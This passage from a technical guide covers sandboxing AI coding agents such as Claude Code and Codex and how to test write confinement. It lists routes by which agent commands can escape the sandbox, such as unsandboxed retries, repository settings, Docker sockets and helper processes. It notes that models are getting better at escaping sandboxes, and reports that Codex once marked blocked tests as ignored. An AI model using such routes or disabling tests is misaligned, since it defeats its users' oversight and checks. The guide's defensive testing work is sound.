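| `.env` files and private keys in the project | writable | reading, writing and deleting blocked |

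The Codex column follows OpenAI's published list and treats everything else in the workspace as writable. Codex's list is safer for Git because it doesn't depend on knowing which files in `.git` matter. cplt's list is more convenient for an agent that commits, and it also protects secrets, which Ana's write policy doesn't cover.

The cplt column fits macOS better than Linux. navikt acknowledges that file-level protection on Linux doesn't yet match that on macOS. On Linux, cplt uses Landlock, with Bubblewrap as an option, and Landlock alone can't block writes to `.git/config` inside a writable project. Anyone relying on that part of the list under Linux should check it with Bubblewrap enabled.

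Both lists leave VS Code's task files writable by default, although Ana's editor may later run the commands in them. In Codex, she can make these files read-only by adding the entry `".vscode" = "read"`. OpenAI's example policy has the same kind of entry for `.devcontainer`.

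## What a correct write policy leaves open

Even if the kernel enforces Ana's policy perfectly, her contracts can still change. Parts of the agent may run outside the sandbox, and so do many programs that a command can send requests to.

### Wrapping each command or the whole agent

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but not the built-in tools the agent may use to edit `cart.js`. According to Anthropic, several helper processes also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. These include local MCP servers, the status line program, and hooks, which are commands that run at fixed points in a session. Suppose Ana installs an MCP server that exports database tables, and the model gives it a path in `Documents`. The server can write there even if the sandbox blocks writes to that folder.

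Claude Code's sandbox settings can be misleading, because adding a file to the sandbox's list of unreadable files stops shell commands from reading it but doesn't stop the built-in Read tool. A permission rule that denies reading blocks both, because Claude Code merges such rules into the sandbox's configuration. OpenAI says the Codex sandbox covers built-in file operations as well as commands.

The alternative is to start the whole agent inside a sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a separate program for this, the sandbox runtime. The command `srt claude` starts Claude Code under Seatbelt or Bubblewrap, and the same limits then apply to its file tools, hooks and MCP servers. Codex users can get a similar result by running Codex in a container and turning off its own sandbox.

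| | Each command | The whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| File tools, hooks, MCP servers | partly or entirely outside | inside |
| What the sandbox must allow | what the commands need | also the agent's settings, login data and connection to the model |
| Who applies the limit | the harness, for every command | a launcher, once |
| Letting one command out | possible after approval | impossible from inside |

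The wider boundary has to let Claude Code write to `~/.claude`, which holds its settings, and by default every command it runs gets the same permission. Anthropic warns that a session could leave behind hooks or MCP servers that run without a sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code. The runtime blocks writes to some of the relevant files, and Ana has to deny the rest herself. On macOS, the runtime's built-in denials apply whenever a write happens, but on Linux it builds its list of blocked paths once at launch, so it doesn't protect the hooks of a repository that the agent clones later.

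OpenAI warns that a malicious project in a container without the inner sandbox can send out anything it finds, including Codex's own credentials.

A per-command sandbox inside a container or virtual machine gives the commands tighter limits than the agent has. In an unprivileged container, however, Claude Code's sandbox needs a special setting to start, which Anthropic says considerably weakens security.

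While Ana is at her desk approving file edits, the per-command sandbox is probably enough. For unattended runs, Anthropic considers it insufficient and recommends a boundary around the whole process.

### Requests to programs outside the sandbox

A command can also change a file indirectly, by sending a request to a service outside the sandbox. For example, Docker starts containers on request, and a database can export tables to files. The sandbox's file rules don't apply to what these services write.

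Either the sandbox has to block the request, or the service has to recognise that the sender has fewer rights than Ana.

On Linux, most such requests go through UNIX sockets. Landlock can block connections to sockets outside its domain on recent kernels, but Bubblewrap's read-only mounts can't, because they prevent changes to the socket file but still let messages through. Claude Code therefore has an optional seccomp filter that blocks UNIX sockets, which users may have to install separately. On WSL2, the filter also controls whether a sandboxed command can start Windows programs, because Linux passes those requests to Windows through a UNIX socket. Anthropic warns against making an exception for Docker's socket, because access to it amounts to access to the host.

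Rules on new connections don't affect a connection that is already open. The launcher has to close those, just as it closes inherited files.

On macOS, programs look up system services by name. The SBPL operation `mach-lookup` controls these lookups, and a profile that denies by default can permit individual services:

```
(deny default)
(allow mach-lookup
    (global-name "com.apple.system.opendirectoryd.libinfo"))
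```

This rule lets a command look up user accounts, which many programs do when they start. Ana's short profile doesn't limit lookups, so she should use a profile that denies by default when she runs code she doesn't trust.

macOS programs can also control one another through messages called Apple Events. Claude Code's sandbox blocks them by default. If Ana allows them, a sandboxed command can start other applications outside the sandbox. Claude Code ignores this setting in a project's own files, so a repository can't turn it on.

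On Windows, programs contact services through objects such as named pipes, which have ACLs. A write-restricted token therefore blocks some requests, but not those to a pipe open to Everyone. Codex's separate accounts add protection when a service checks the sender's account, because the request comes from `CodexSandboxOffline` instead of Ana and the service can refuse it.

A write policy doesn't stop a command from connecting to services that listen on the same computer's network ports, so blocking those connections takes a network restriction. A debugger or test database on Ana's machine may accept commands without a password. On macOS, Claude Code has a setting that lets commands connect to such ports, but it opens all of them. On Linux, each sandboxed command has its own set of local ports, so it can reach a server it started but can't directly reach one outside the sandbox.

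These blocks stop some legitimate work, such as tests that need Docker. Where possible, the tests should start their own database inside the sandbox.

### Where the policy comes from

The writable roots must come from someone the user trusts, not from the model. The harness may use the working directory in a tool call to decide where a command starts, but must not use it to decide where the command can write. A Codex defect fixed in version 0.39.0 allowed the model's working directory to determine where a command could write. OSV's *Codex has sandbox bypass due to bug in path configuration logic* (2025) lists the defect as high severity.

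Ana can still choose too broad a workspace. If she starts the agent in her home directory instead of `shop`, the workspace contains `Documents`, and the sandbox correctly lets the agent change her contracts. A harness can ask for confirmation when the starting directory is a home directory or the root of a disk.

A cloned repository is another source that may influence the policy, because it can include settings for the agent. A safe harness lets any source tighten the policy, but only trusted sources widen it. Let Aₛ be the places that a source s wants to make writable, and Dₛ the places it wants to protect. The permitted places are then

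W = (⋃ Aₛ over trusted sources s) \ (⋃ Dₛ over all sources s).

A malicious repository can then make the agent less useful but can't give it access to `Documents`.

Claude Code follows this rule only in part. A repository can't switch off file isolation, but by default its settings can add writable directories and name commands that run outside the sandbox. Claude Code ignores these additions when the user or an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory. According to Anthropic, Ana can make it mandatory by turning off unsandboxed retries with the `--settings` option when she starts the program. This protection covers all the settings that loosen the sandbox only in version 2.1.285 or later.

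A correct policy can also fail to load. The sandbox runtime refuses to start if its usual settings file is invalid, but it starts with built-in defaults if the file is missing. The harness should show the resolved writable roots at startup so that Ana can compare them with what she intended.

### When the system can't enforce the whole policy

An old kernel may support only part of a policy, and a new laptop may lack Bubblewrap. The harness can then either enforce what the system supports (best effort) or fail closed.

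Salaün strongly recommends best effort for Landlock because developers don't know which kernel their users have, and partial protection is better than none. If a media player refused to start on an old kernel, its users would probably switch to a player without a sandbox. Under best effort, even the oldest supported kernel limits what a flaw in the player can do, and newer kernels limit it further without any change to the program.

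This argument assumes that the program would run the same way without the sandbox, but people often give an agent more freedom *because* it has a sandbox. Claude Code has a mode that runs sandboxed commands without permission prompts, on the grounds that the sandbox contains them. If the sandbox became weaker and the prompts didn't return, Ana would be worse off than with an ordinary agent that asked about every command.

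If Claude Code can't start a sandbox, by default it runs commands without one. The ordinary permission rules then decide which commands need a prompt, because automatic approval applies only to sandboxed commands. This is a reasonable fallback for someone who reads the prompts. It offers little protection if Ana has approved broad groups of commands in advance, and none in the mode that skips permission prompts.

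Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives a configuration that fails closed:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The second setting stops Claude Code from starting without a working sandbox. The third prevents the model from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox. Companies can impose these settings on all their developers, but then Claude Code won't start on native Windows, where it has no sandbox.

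If a harness refuses to run because a sandbox component is missing, a user with a deadline may well turn the sandbox off and give the agent full access. The error message should therefore name the missing component and offer a safer alternative, such as installing it or approving each command.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the harness separates protections the user relies on from features that are merely useful. Ana relies on her contracts staying unchanged, so the harness should fail closed if the kernel can't stop a command from emptying them. If the kernel only lacks better logging of refused writes, the harness can continue.

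OpenAI's two Windows sandboxes show the same distinction. OpenAI calls the unelevated version weaker, but still useful where company policy blocks setup that needs administrator approval. This version still limits writes but lacks the firewall rule. That is acceptable for Ana's write policy, but not for someone who relies on the sandbox to keep source code on the computer.

### Approvals that run a command unsandboxed

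Some commands fail inside any reasonable sandbox, so products let users make exceptions. In Claude Code, the model can ask to rerun a failed command without the sandbox. In the default mode, the user sees a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". In other modes, a second model may decide whether to allow the command, or it may run without any review.

An older approval can also apply to a request to retry a command outside the sandbox. Suppose Ana once allowed all commands that begin with `npm run`, and a build now fails because the sandbox blocks a write to a cache in her home directory. According to Anthropic, her old rule also approves the retry, so the build runs again with all her rights and without a prompt. She can prevent this by turning off retries or by adding a rule that always requires a prompt before one.

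Permanent exceptions carry the same risk. A rule that lets a project script run outside the sandbox effectively gives the agent Ana's full access, because the agent can edit the script. If the command only needs one more directory, Anthropic recommends making that directory writable and keeping the command sandboxed. OpenAI often prefers an exception for a specific command over a broader sandbox. For file writes, Anthropic's advice seems safer because an unsandboxed command exposes everything Ana can change, not just the files in an extra cache directory. OpenAI's approach makes more sense when a tool would otherwise need access to a large part of the disk.

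OpenAI has Codex's reviewing model look for destructive actions, attempts to find passwords and keys, and lasting changes that weaken security. If the review crashes or times out, the action doesn't run, so a failed review doesn't count as approval. The reviewer can still misjudge a command.

A person can make the same mistake, especially after many approval requests. Each request should state that the command will run outside the sandbox and explain why it failed inside. Ana can then approve the one write the command needs instead of giving it all her rights.

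### What remains even if no command gets out

A confined command can still read Ana's passwords and keys unless she blocks the files that hold them. Codex can make chosen files unreadable. File rules don't cover environment variables, the named values that a process passes to its children, and these often contain access tokens. Claude Code can remove listed variables before it starts a command. It can also replace a token with a placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox then puts the real value into requests to approved servers, so the command can use the token without receiving it. None of this changes what the agent sends to the model's provider, which includes every file that the model reads.

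With network access, a command can send those secrets elsewhere and change things that no local policy covers. For example, it could use Ana's hosting token to delete the online copy of her repository while leaving every file on her disk intact. Codex turns off network access for commands by default, whereas Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* lists a default macOS profile that restricts writes but allows network use. If commands need the network, Ana should permit only a few hosts and give the commands a token with limited rights. A broad permission, such as one for all of `github.com`, still gives a command places to send her data.

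A correct policy still lets an agent delete every source file in `shop`, because the workspace is writable. OpenAI advises users to commit often and start each task on a separate branch with no uncommitted changes. With `shop/.git` read-only, a confined command can't delete the commit history, so Ana can restore every committed file. She can't restore a local test database or a settings file that Git ignores, so those need a backup outside the writable roots. Write confinement also doesn't limit how much data a command can write. A faulty test could fill the disk and stop other programs from saving their work, unless the workspace has a size limit.

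Finally, the kernel will sometimes have flaws that let a command get around the write policy. Updates fix known flaws, and blocking kernel functions that the commands don't need gives an attacker fewer functions to exploit. Microsoft points to research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. This weakens an assumption behind process sandboxes for agents, that only code written by a determined human attacker will look for such flaws.

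### When a virtual machine is better

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a command that exploits a flaw to take control of that kernel doesn't automatically control Ana's computer. The attacker would also need a flaw in the software that separates the virtual machine from her computer, or something useful that Ana has shared with the virtual machine.

This extra boundary is worth the effort when Ana runs code she expects to be hostile, such as a suspicious package she wants to examine. It also suits long unattended runs where the agent installs unfamiliar software. Microsoft recommends small virtual machines for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted code from outside, and Anthropic recommends virtual machines when a security policy requires a separate kernel.

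Another reason is compatibility. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and running Docker commands outside it gives the agent broad access to the host. Docker Sandboxes, a product from Docker, gives the agent a small virtual machine with its own Docker service. Requests to that service affect containers inside the virtual machine instead of Ana's system.

For everyday work on `shop`, a process sandbox is usually more practical than a virtual machine because it uses the compilers and packages Ana already has. A virtual machine needs its own copies and a way to exchange files with the host.

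The directories Ana shares with the virtual machine matter as much as its separate kernel. If she gives it write access to the real `shop`, an agent inside can still delete her code or leave a script that harms her when she runs it outside. Sharing a separate copy avoids the immediate damage, provided she reviews the changes before bringing them back. If she shares her whole home directory with write access, the agent can change `Documents` without attacking either kernel, which leaves her contracts less safe than they would be in the process sandbox.

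## Designing a test that can show a failure

Documentation describes what a sandbox should block, but finding out what it actually blocks on a particular computer requires attempting a write. Ana can run a sandboxed command that tries to change a letter saved in `Documents`, then check whether the letter changed. But she could easily write a test that passes even when the sandbox does nothing.

### What an error message leaves open

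A test that passes whenever the forbidden write returns an error can pass even if the sandbox didn't block the write, because a mistyped path or a full disk also causes an error. One of Chromium's tests tries to start a program and counts the Windows errors "access denied", "file not found" and "not enough quota" as denials, so it would also count a misspelt program name as a denial.

An error doesn't prove that the files are intact, either. A command that tries to delete a directory of forty letters may delete thirty-nine, fail on the last one and report an error.

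Reports of success are no more reliable. A program reports success or failure with a number called an exit code, usually 0 for success. A shell script normally returns the exit code of its last command, so a final `echo` can hide an earlier refusal. A command may also write successfully to a temporary directory that Bubblewrap created just for it, leaving the real disk unchanged. The sample code in Salaün's guide returns 0 when the kernel lacks Landlock.

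### Comparing files from outside the sandbox

The test should check the files themselves. An *observer*, a program outside the sandbox, puts canary files (disposable files used only to detect changes) in the places the sandbox should protect. It records their state, starts the sandboxed command, waits for it to finish and records the state again. Any difference in a protected place is a failure, whatever the command reported.

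A confined process would be poorly suited to checking the test's results, because it may have a different view of the filesystem and may lack the rights to clean up. *selftests/landlock* (Salaün, 2021), Landlock's own test suite, handles the cleanup problem by restricting a child process in each filesystem test. The parent keeps its rights and removes the test files afterwards, even if the child failed.

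The observer needs more than the contents of each canary:

| What the observer records | What a difference reveals |
|---|---|
| contents and length | overwriting, appending, truncating |
| names in every directory | creating, deleting, renaming, new links |
| the number by which the filesystem identifies the file | replacement by another file with the same name and contents |
| the count of hard links | a new name somewhere else on the disk |
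| permissions or ACL, owner, extended attributes, modification time | changes to attributes |

On Windows, the observer should also list alternate data streams, which are extra named streams of data in an NTFS file. An ordinary directory listing doesn't show them. *Windows Sandbox Security Details* includes a test of writing such a stream inside the workspace. The early Codex sandbox was supposed to block the write but allowed it.

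Each attempt should write a new random text. If the command wrote what the canary already contained, the observer could miss a successful overwrite.

### Three controls for every case

An unchanged canary proves little if the write could never have succeeded. Each case therefore needs three controls:

- **Unconfined write:** the same operation on the same target succeeds without the sandbox.
- **Permitted write:** the same operation succeeds in `shop` with the sandbox.
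- **Start signal:** the sandboxed program reports that it is running just before it attempts the forbidden write, and reports again afterwards.

Repeating the write without the sandbox exposes targets that Ana could never change. For example, a test might try to create a file in `/etc`, a directory of system settings that belongs to the administrator. Ordinary permissions block this with or without a sandbox, so the test always passes. Chromium (2012) uses a similar pair of tests for a memory limit. One checks that a sandboxed program fails to allocate 256 megabytes under the limit, and the other checks that the allocation succeeds without the limit.

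The permitted write shows whether the sandbox is blocking every write. Codex, for example, may start in read-only mode in a newly created test folder. Every forbidden write then fails, so a test that checked only those writes would pass without testing the policy Ana wants to use. The permitted write in `shop` would also fail, which would show that the wrong policy was active.

The start signal shows whether the program ran. According to Trail of Bits, a syntax error in a Seatbelt profile leads to exit code 65. The command doesn't start, so the canary stays unchanged. Chromium's suite has a test called "ping" that only checks whether a program in the sandbox can answer. In one early Codex test, the sandbox exited before the expected output appeared. OpenAI listed it as a failure because the result couldn't show whether the protection worked.

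The program should also report its identity and restrictions. In the GitHub discussion *Help test experimental Windows sandbox*, a Codex user reported that a command could write outside the workspace. The user ran `whoami`, which prints the current account, and saw the normal login instead of the sandbox account. An experimental feature the user had turned on was apparently running commands outside the sandbox. After the user turned it off, the account changed and the same write failed.

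A Chromium test program reads its own access token to check that it contains restricting SIDs. On Linux, the test report should state which mechanisms are active. viyatb-oai's *fix*, a change to Codex's older sandbox, let the sandbox continue with Landlock alone if the system refused to create the namespaces for read-only mounts. The same test could then find `.git` protected on one machine and writable on another.

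If a control fails, the test result is invalid and doesn't count as a pass. Chromium's test runner reports a denial, a missing file, a timeout and a sandbox it couldn't configure as separate results. A skipped test doesn't count as a pass either. When OpenAI used Codex to develop Codex, the agent sometimes marked two tests as ignored because they needed the network, which the sandbox blocked. If nobody had noticed, the change would have disabled those tests for every developer.

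### One complete test

The unconfined write changes its target, so the test must never use Ana's own documents. She should create a separate test account with its own `shop`, `shop-old` and `Documents`, and have the observer build a fresh copy of these directories for every run. Then, if the sandbox fails or the test program has a bug, only canaries are lost.

The disposable directories should be on the same kind of filesystem as the real ones. Before Chromium tests file access on Windows, it checks that the drives support ACLs, because a drive without them can't provide the protection being tested.

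In the pseudocode below, `PROBE` is the program that attempts the write:

```
program PROBE(operation, target, token):
    print "start", token, own identity and restrictions
    error = perform(operation, target, token)
    print "end", token, error

function RUN(operation, place, confined):
    tree   = new disposable directories, with canaries in every place
    token  = new random text
    before = snapshot(tree)
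    start PROBE(operation, canary in tree/place, token),
        through the harness's launcher if confined
    wait until PROBE and all its descendants have ended;
        after 30 seconds, kill them and note a timeout
    after  = snapshot(tree)
    delete tree
    return PROBE's output, any timeout, differences(before, after)

function TEST(operation, place):
    free      = RUN(operation, place,  confined = no)
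    permitted = RUN(operation, "shop", confined = yes)
    forbidden = RUN(operation, place,  confined = yes)

    if permitted or forbidden changed anything outside the permitted places:
        return FAIL
    if free did not make the expected change:
        return INVALID: "the write fails even without the sandbox"
    if permitted did not make the expected change:
        return INVALID: "the operation fails even in the workspace"
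    if forbidden timed out, lacks "start" or "end" with its token,
            or reports the wrong identity or restrictions:
        return INVALID: "the attempt did not run as intended"
    return PASS
```

`TEST("overwrite", "Documents")` passes if the unconfined run changes the letter, the permitted run changes a file in `shop`, and the forbidden run changes nothing. The check for `FAIL` comes first because a changed canary matters even when a control has failed.

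The test passes the command directly to the launcher. If a language model were asked to overwrite the letter instead, it might refuse, and the canary would remain intact for a reason unrelated to the sandbox.

The observer must run outside any sandbox. If Ana asks her agent to run these tests, the observer inherits the agent's limits, and the write that is meant to be unconfined fails. OpenAI had a related problem when Codex ran its own tests under Seatbelt, and added an environment variable that marks processes already in a sandbox.

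### The matrix for `shop`

Each combination of an operation and a place is a separate case, and the table shows which ones Ana's policy permits. `shop/last-year` is a symbolic link to `shop-old` that the observer creates before launch. The shared folder is one that every account can write to, such as `C:\Exchange` on her Windows machine. For a hard link, the existing file is in the place named in the column heading, and the new name is in `shop`.

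| Operation | `shop` | temporary directory | `shop/.git` | `shop-old` | `Documents` | through `shop/last-year` | shared folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| create a file | **yes** | yes | **no** | no | **no** | no | no |
| overwrite | **yes** | **yes** | **no** | **no** | **no** | **no** | **no** |
| append | **yes** | yes | no | no | **no** | no | no |
| truncate | **yes** | yes | no | no | **no** | no | no |
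| delete | **yes** | yes | **no** | no | **no** | no | no |
| rename | **yes** | yes | **no** | no | **no** | no | no |
| make a hard link | **yes** | yes | no | no | **no** | no | no |
| make a symbolic link | **yes** | yes | no | no | **no** | no | no |
| make a directory | **yes** | yes | no | no | **no** | no | no |
| change permissions | **yes** | yes | **no** | no | **no** | no | no |

Testing 10 operations in 7 places on 3 operating systems gives 210 cells, each needing a confined run. The policy forbids the write in 150 of them, and those also need an unconfined run. The `shop` column can supply the permitted writes, and the start signal needs no run of its own, so the total is 210 + 150 = 360 runs, or 12 minutes if each takes two seconds.

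The number of cells grows quickly with further variations. If the command, its child, its grandchild and a background process each tried every cell, there would be 840 cells, not counting controls.

Ana can choose a smaller set of cells that depend on different rules or checks. She can try every operation in `Documents` to see whether the sandbox covers each kind of write, and repeat them in `shop` as controls. She can then overwrite a file in each of the other five places to test the remaining boundaries, including the one between `shop` and its sibling `shop-old`.

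`shop/.git` needs extra test cases because the sandbox has to block writes to it inside an otherwise writable directory. These cases cover creating a file in `.git`, such as a hook, as well as deleting, renaming and changing permissions, which a rule against overwriting might miss.

The smaller set, in bold, has 10 + 10 + 5 + 4 = 29 cells per system, or 87 in total. With the unconfined runs, the total is 141 runs instead of 360. The smaller set leaves out cells that probably depend on checks already covered. For example, a sandbox that blocks overwriting a file in `shop-old` and truncating one in `Documents` will probably also block truncating one in `shop-old`. A developer could run the smaller set after every change to the harness and the full matrix for each new version of the operating system.

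The test matrix should keep cases that the sandbox is known to fail. On Windows, a write-restricted token that includes Everyone will fail the shared-folder case, and leaving that case out would make the sandbox look better than it is.

### Processes, links and handles

Some failures depend on which process makes the write, or on what existed before the command started. They need cases of their own:

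| Case | What the sandboxed program tries | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| child and grandchild | each overwrites its own canary in `Documents` | a process doesn't inherit the limit |
| background process | overwrites a canary after the command has ended | the limit ends with the command |
| move across the boundary | moves a file from `shop` over a letter in `Documents` | the sandbox checks only one of the two directories |
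| different spelling | changes `shop/.GIT/config` where the filesystem ignores case | the policy protects only one spelling |
| missing protected directory | creates the directory and puts settings in it | the policy covers only paths that exist at launch |
| workspace reached through a link | changes a protected path after the harness starts in a linked directory | the harness resolves the workspace and the protected path differently |
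| hard link made before launch | overwrites a package file that also has a name in `shop-old` | the setup doesn't detect names on both sides of the boundary |
| file opened before launch | writes to every descriptor or handle it inherited | the launcher passes on an open file |
| working directory | writes in `shop-old` after a tool call names it as the working directory | the model can move the boundary |
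| earlier workspace | changes `shop-old` after an earlier session there | old permissions remain on the disk |

Several of these come from defects that developers found in Codex. Early Windows tests showed that the sandbox treated `.GiT` and `.git` as different directories. *codex-linux-sandbox* records a test from March 2026 for a command that creates a missing `.codex` directory, and tests from April for linked workspaces and linked protected directories. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), the working-directory defect affected versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0. In February, OpenAI (2026) also gave each workspace its own SID on Windows to keep a sandbox in one workspace from writing to another.

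The background process can produce a false pass. If it writes after two seconds but the observer checks after one, the canary will still be intact. The observer should wait for the process to report its attempt and for all descendants to end. Chromium's test program has a function that waits for all the processes it tracks to end.

To test writing through a file opened before launch, the launcher itself must have the canary open for writing. If only the observer has it open, the sandboxed command has nothing to inherit. In the unconfined run, the launcher deliberately passes the open file to the program to confirm that the program would find and use it.

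The hard-link case will normally fail on all three systems if the harness just starts the command. On macOS and Linux, the kernel checks the name in `shop` and not the file's other names. On Windows, it checks the one ACL that all the names share, and the setup program has already given the sandbox write access in that ACL. The case passes only if the setup program finds hard-linked files and either refuses to continue or replaces them with copies. The test needs a separate expected result for a refusal, because otherwise the missing start signal would make it invalid.

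A disposable account has no old programs, no approvals from earlier sessions and no folders with unusual permissions, so tests there can miss failures that these cause. Ana should repeat a few harmless cases under her own account, with new canary files next to her real documents. These runs should only overwrite or append to the canaries, because a faulty deletion test could remove her real documents.

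### What a pass supports

Write confinement must hold for every write by every process in the tree. If even one canary file outside the permitted places changes, confinement has failed for that version and configuration, however many other cases pass. Codex's early Windows sandbox passed 37 of 41 tests, but it wouldn't necessarily stop 90% of forbidden writes, because a program that makes a request the sandbox misses may succeed every time.

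Passing tests support the claim only for the cases they tried. Salaün reports that Landlock's tests in 2021 ran 93.6% of its lines. The rest dealt with internal errors, such as a lack of memory, and with race conditions, where the result depends on timing. Running more of the sandbox's code doesn't remove the limit, because a line that a test has run may still behave wrongly for an input that nobody tried.

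For most cells, repeating the same request adds little because the kernel will probably give the same answer. Repetition helps when timing matters, for example when another process replaces a directory with a link while the harness is setting up the sandbox. Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The probability of seeing no failure in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An approximate 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make this result only 5% likely:

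(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30. If Ana sees no failure in 300 runs, the upper bound is about 1%, which still allows ten failures in a thousand commands. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure.

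She can't add up passes from different cells this way, because 87 cells that each pass once are not 87 trials of the same event. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states that the trials must be independent and have a constant probability. Three hundred runs in a row on an idle laptop may all have nearly the same timing, and the rate may be higher when the laptop is busy. Varying the delays and the load gives a more useful sample, but the bound applies only to that mixture of conditions.

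Random tests can miss a flaw that an attacker can trigger deliberately. Suppose the sandbox always fails under exactly one of a thousand equally likely timings and never under the others. The average failure rate is 0.1%, and 300 random runs have a 74% chance of missing the flaw (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). An attacker who knows the timing and can reproduce it succeeds every time, and an attacker without that knowledge can keep trying.

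Removing a suspected race is better than running more tests. Landlock, for example, avoids races over a replaced directory by tying each rule to an open directory instead of a path.

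## Running the tests on macOS, Linux and Windows

Ana's policy is the same on every computer, but each sandbox has its own gaps and error codes, so the tests need a separate list of expected results for each operating system.

One line of the policy forbids commands from changing `shop/.git`, and a test checks this by trying to overwrite `shop/.git/config`. On macOS, the attempt should fail with EPERM. On Linux, it should fail with EROFS under Bubblewrap, but it will succeed under Landlock alone, which can't exclude a directory from a broader grant. On Windows, it should fail with "access denied" (error 5) if the harness has added its deny entry.

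Whether a case passes depends only on the policy, so the run under Landlock alone counts as a failure even though the developer expected it. The expected results help the developer notice unexpected ones, such as a known failure that now passes because somebody has fixed the gap or the test has stopped working. The error code can indicate which mechanism refused the write. If a harness that should use Bubblewrap produces EACCES instead of EROFS, it may have fallen back to Landlock.

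### Expected results by operation

The table covers attempts to change a letter in `Documents` under the example profile, ruleset, Bubblewrap command and token for `shop`. The ruleset handles every write access right the kernel supports. Bold marks a forbidden change that the sandbox allows, and a question mark means the test must be run to find out the result.

| Operation | Seatbelt | Landlock, ABI 1–2 | Landlock, ABI 3 or later | Bubblewrap | Write-restricted token |
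|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| create a file, directory or symbolic link | EPERM | EACCES | EACCES | EROFS | access denied |
| overwrite or append | EPERM | EACCES | EACCES | EROFS | access denied |
| truncate | EPERM ? | **allowed** | EACCES | EROFS | access denied |
| delete | EPERM | EACCES | EACCES | EROFS | access denied ? |
| rename within `Documents` | EPERM ? | EACCES | EACCES | EROFS | access denied ? |
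| move to `shop` | EPERM ? | EACCES or EXDEV | EACCES | EXDEV | access denied ? |
| hard-link into `shop` | ? | EXDEV | EXDEV | EXDEV | ? |
| change permissions or the ACL | EPERM | **allowed** | **allowed** | EROFS | access denied ? |
| change timestamps | EPERM ? | **allowed** | **allowed** | EROFS | access denied ? |
| change extended attributes | EPERM | **allowed** | **allowed** | EROFS | access denied ? |
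| write through a file opened before launch | **allowed** | **allowed** | **allowed** | **allowed** | **allowed** |

The Seatbelt column relies on the operation names that Trail of Bits lists. `file-write-create`, `file-write-data`, `file-write-unlink`, `file-write-mode` and `file-write-xattr` all match the pattern `file-write*` in Ana's profile. The list also includes `file-link` and `file-clone`, which don't match the pattern. Her profile allows whatever it doesn't deny, so it may let a command hard-link a letter into `shop`. If the test shows this, she should switch to a profile that denies by default. The list has no separate names for truncating, renaming or changing timestamps.

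On Linux, the truncation test should make the `truncate` system call on the path, for example with `os.truncate(path, 0)` in Python. Redirecting output with `>` and running the `truncate` command both open the file for writing, which Landlock blocks on every ABI version. A test that used either one would therefore pass even on an ABI 2 kernel, which can't restrict truncation.

Operations that the policy allows can also fail on some systems. On an ABI 1 kernel, moving a file from `shop/src` to `shop/tests` fails. On Windows, making a symbolic link may fail even in `shop` because it normally requires a privilege that the restricted token lacks. If it fails for this reason, the test result is invalid.

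### Finding out what a machine can enforce

A version number is weak evidence that a sandbox works. Crabbox is a tool that runs a project's commands in sandboxes, and its documentation, *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider*, describes a failure on standard Azure images of Windows 11 24H2 and 25H2. MXC 0.6.1 reported that its preferred method was available, but commands failed because the necessary Windows features were switched off. Crabbox's check therefore starts a harmless sandbox as well as querying MXC for its supported features.

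A test suite can do the same before it runs any cases:

1. Record the operating system, filesystem, account and sandbox version.
2. On Linux, query the Landlock ABI version.
3. Through the harness's launcher, start a program that prints a random word and then tries to overwrite one canary file outside the writable roots.
4. Continue only if the word appears and the canary is intact.

The attempted write is needed because a sandbox can start normally without enforcing anything. If the canary changes, the suite should report a failure. If the word never appears, the suite should report every case on that machine as untested and give the reason.

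The test report must list untested cases separately. If a machine can't run three of the 29 cases in Ana's smaller set, the report should read "26 passed, 3 untested". If the suite leaves those cases out, the report will show 26 passes out of 26, with no sign that three are missing. Before a release, the developer can require every case to have run on at least one macOS, one Linux and one Windows machine.

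If the harness fails closed, a test can also end in a refusal. On an ABI 2 kernel, a harness that relies on Landlock should refuse to run Ana's commands. The suite should record this as a correct refusal, which shows that the harness detected the problem but not how the kernel enforces the policy.

Libraries can hide missing protection. According to Curiosity's *ABI versions*, the Landlock-Sharp library silently drops flags that the running kernel doesn't support, unless the developer opts out. A program that requests protection against file truncation will then start on Linux 6.1 without it. The test suite should therefore record both the rights the program requested and the rights the ruleset handles.

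### Which machines to use

Eight configurations cover the main differences:

| Machine | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| the oldest macOS that the product supports | the profile may use operations that this version lacks |
| macOS 27 | Apple changed its support for ready-made profiles in this release |
| Linux 6.1 | ABI 2, so Landlock can't restrict truncation |
| Linux 6.6 | ABI 3, the minimum for write confinement |
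| Linux 7.3 | ABI 11, the newest in a released kernel |
| Ubuntu 24.04 with default settings | AppArmor may keep Bubblewrap from starting |
| Windows 11 without administrator setup | commands run under the user's own account |
| Windows 11 after administrator setup | commands run under separate accounts |

Apple usually provides security updates for its three newest releases, so macOS 15 is a reasonable oldest version to test. Apple doesn't document the Seatbelt profile language, so it is especially useful to run the tests on both the oldest and newest versions.

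Linux 6.1 predates Landlock ABI 3 and Linux 6.6 includes it. Both are long-term kernels, so people are likely to have them. For a product that uses only Bubblewrap, testing on both kernels matters less than testing on the Ubuntu machine. Codex can use Bubblewrap or Landlock, so its developers need to run the Linux tests once with the default setting and once with the older Landlock setting.

The two Windows configurations should each start from a fresh installation, because administrator setup leaves behind accounts and ACL entries that could change the results of a later test without that setup. Crabbox turns off MXC's ACL-editing fallback by default and advises using the fallback only on an isolated, disposable machine.

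The smaller set takes 47 runs per machine, including the unconfined ones. Eight machines need 376 runs, or about 13 minutes at two seconds each. Starting the virtual machines may well take longer than the tests.

### Conditions that distort the results

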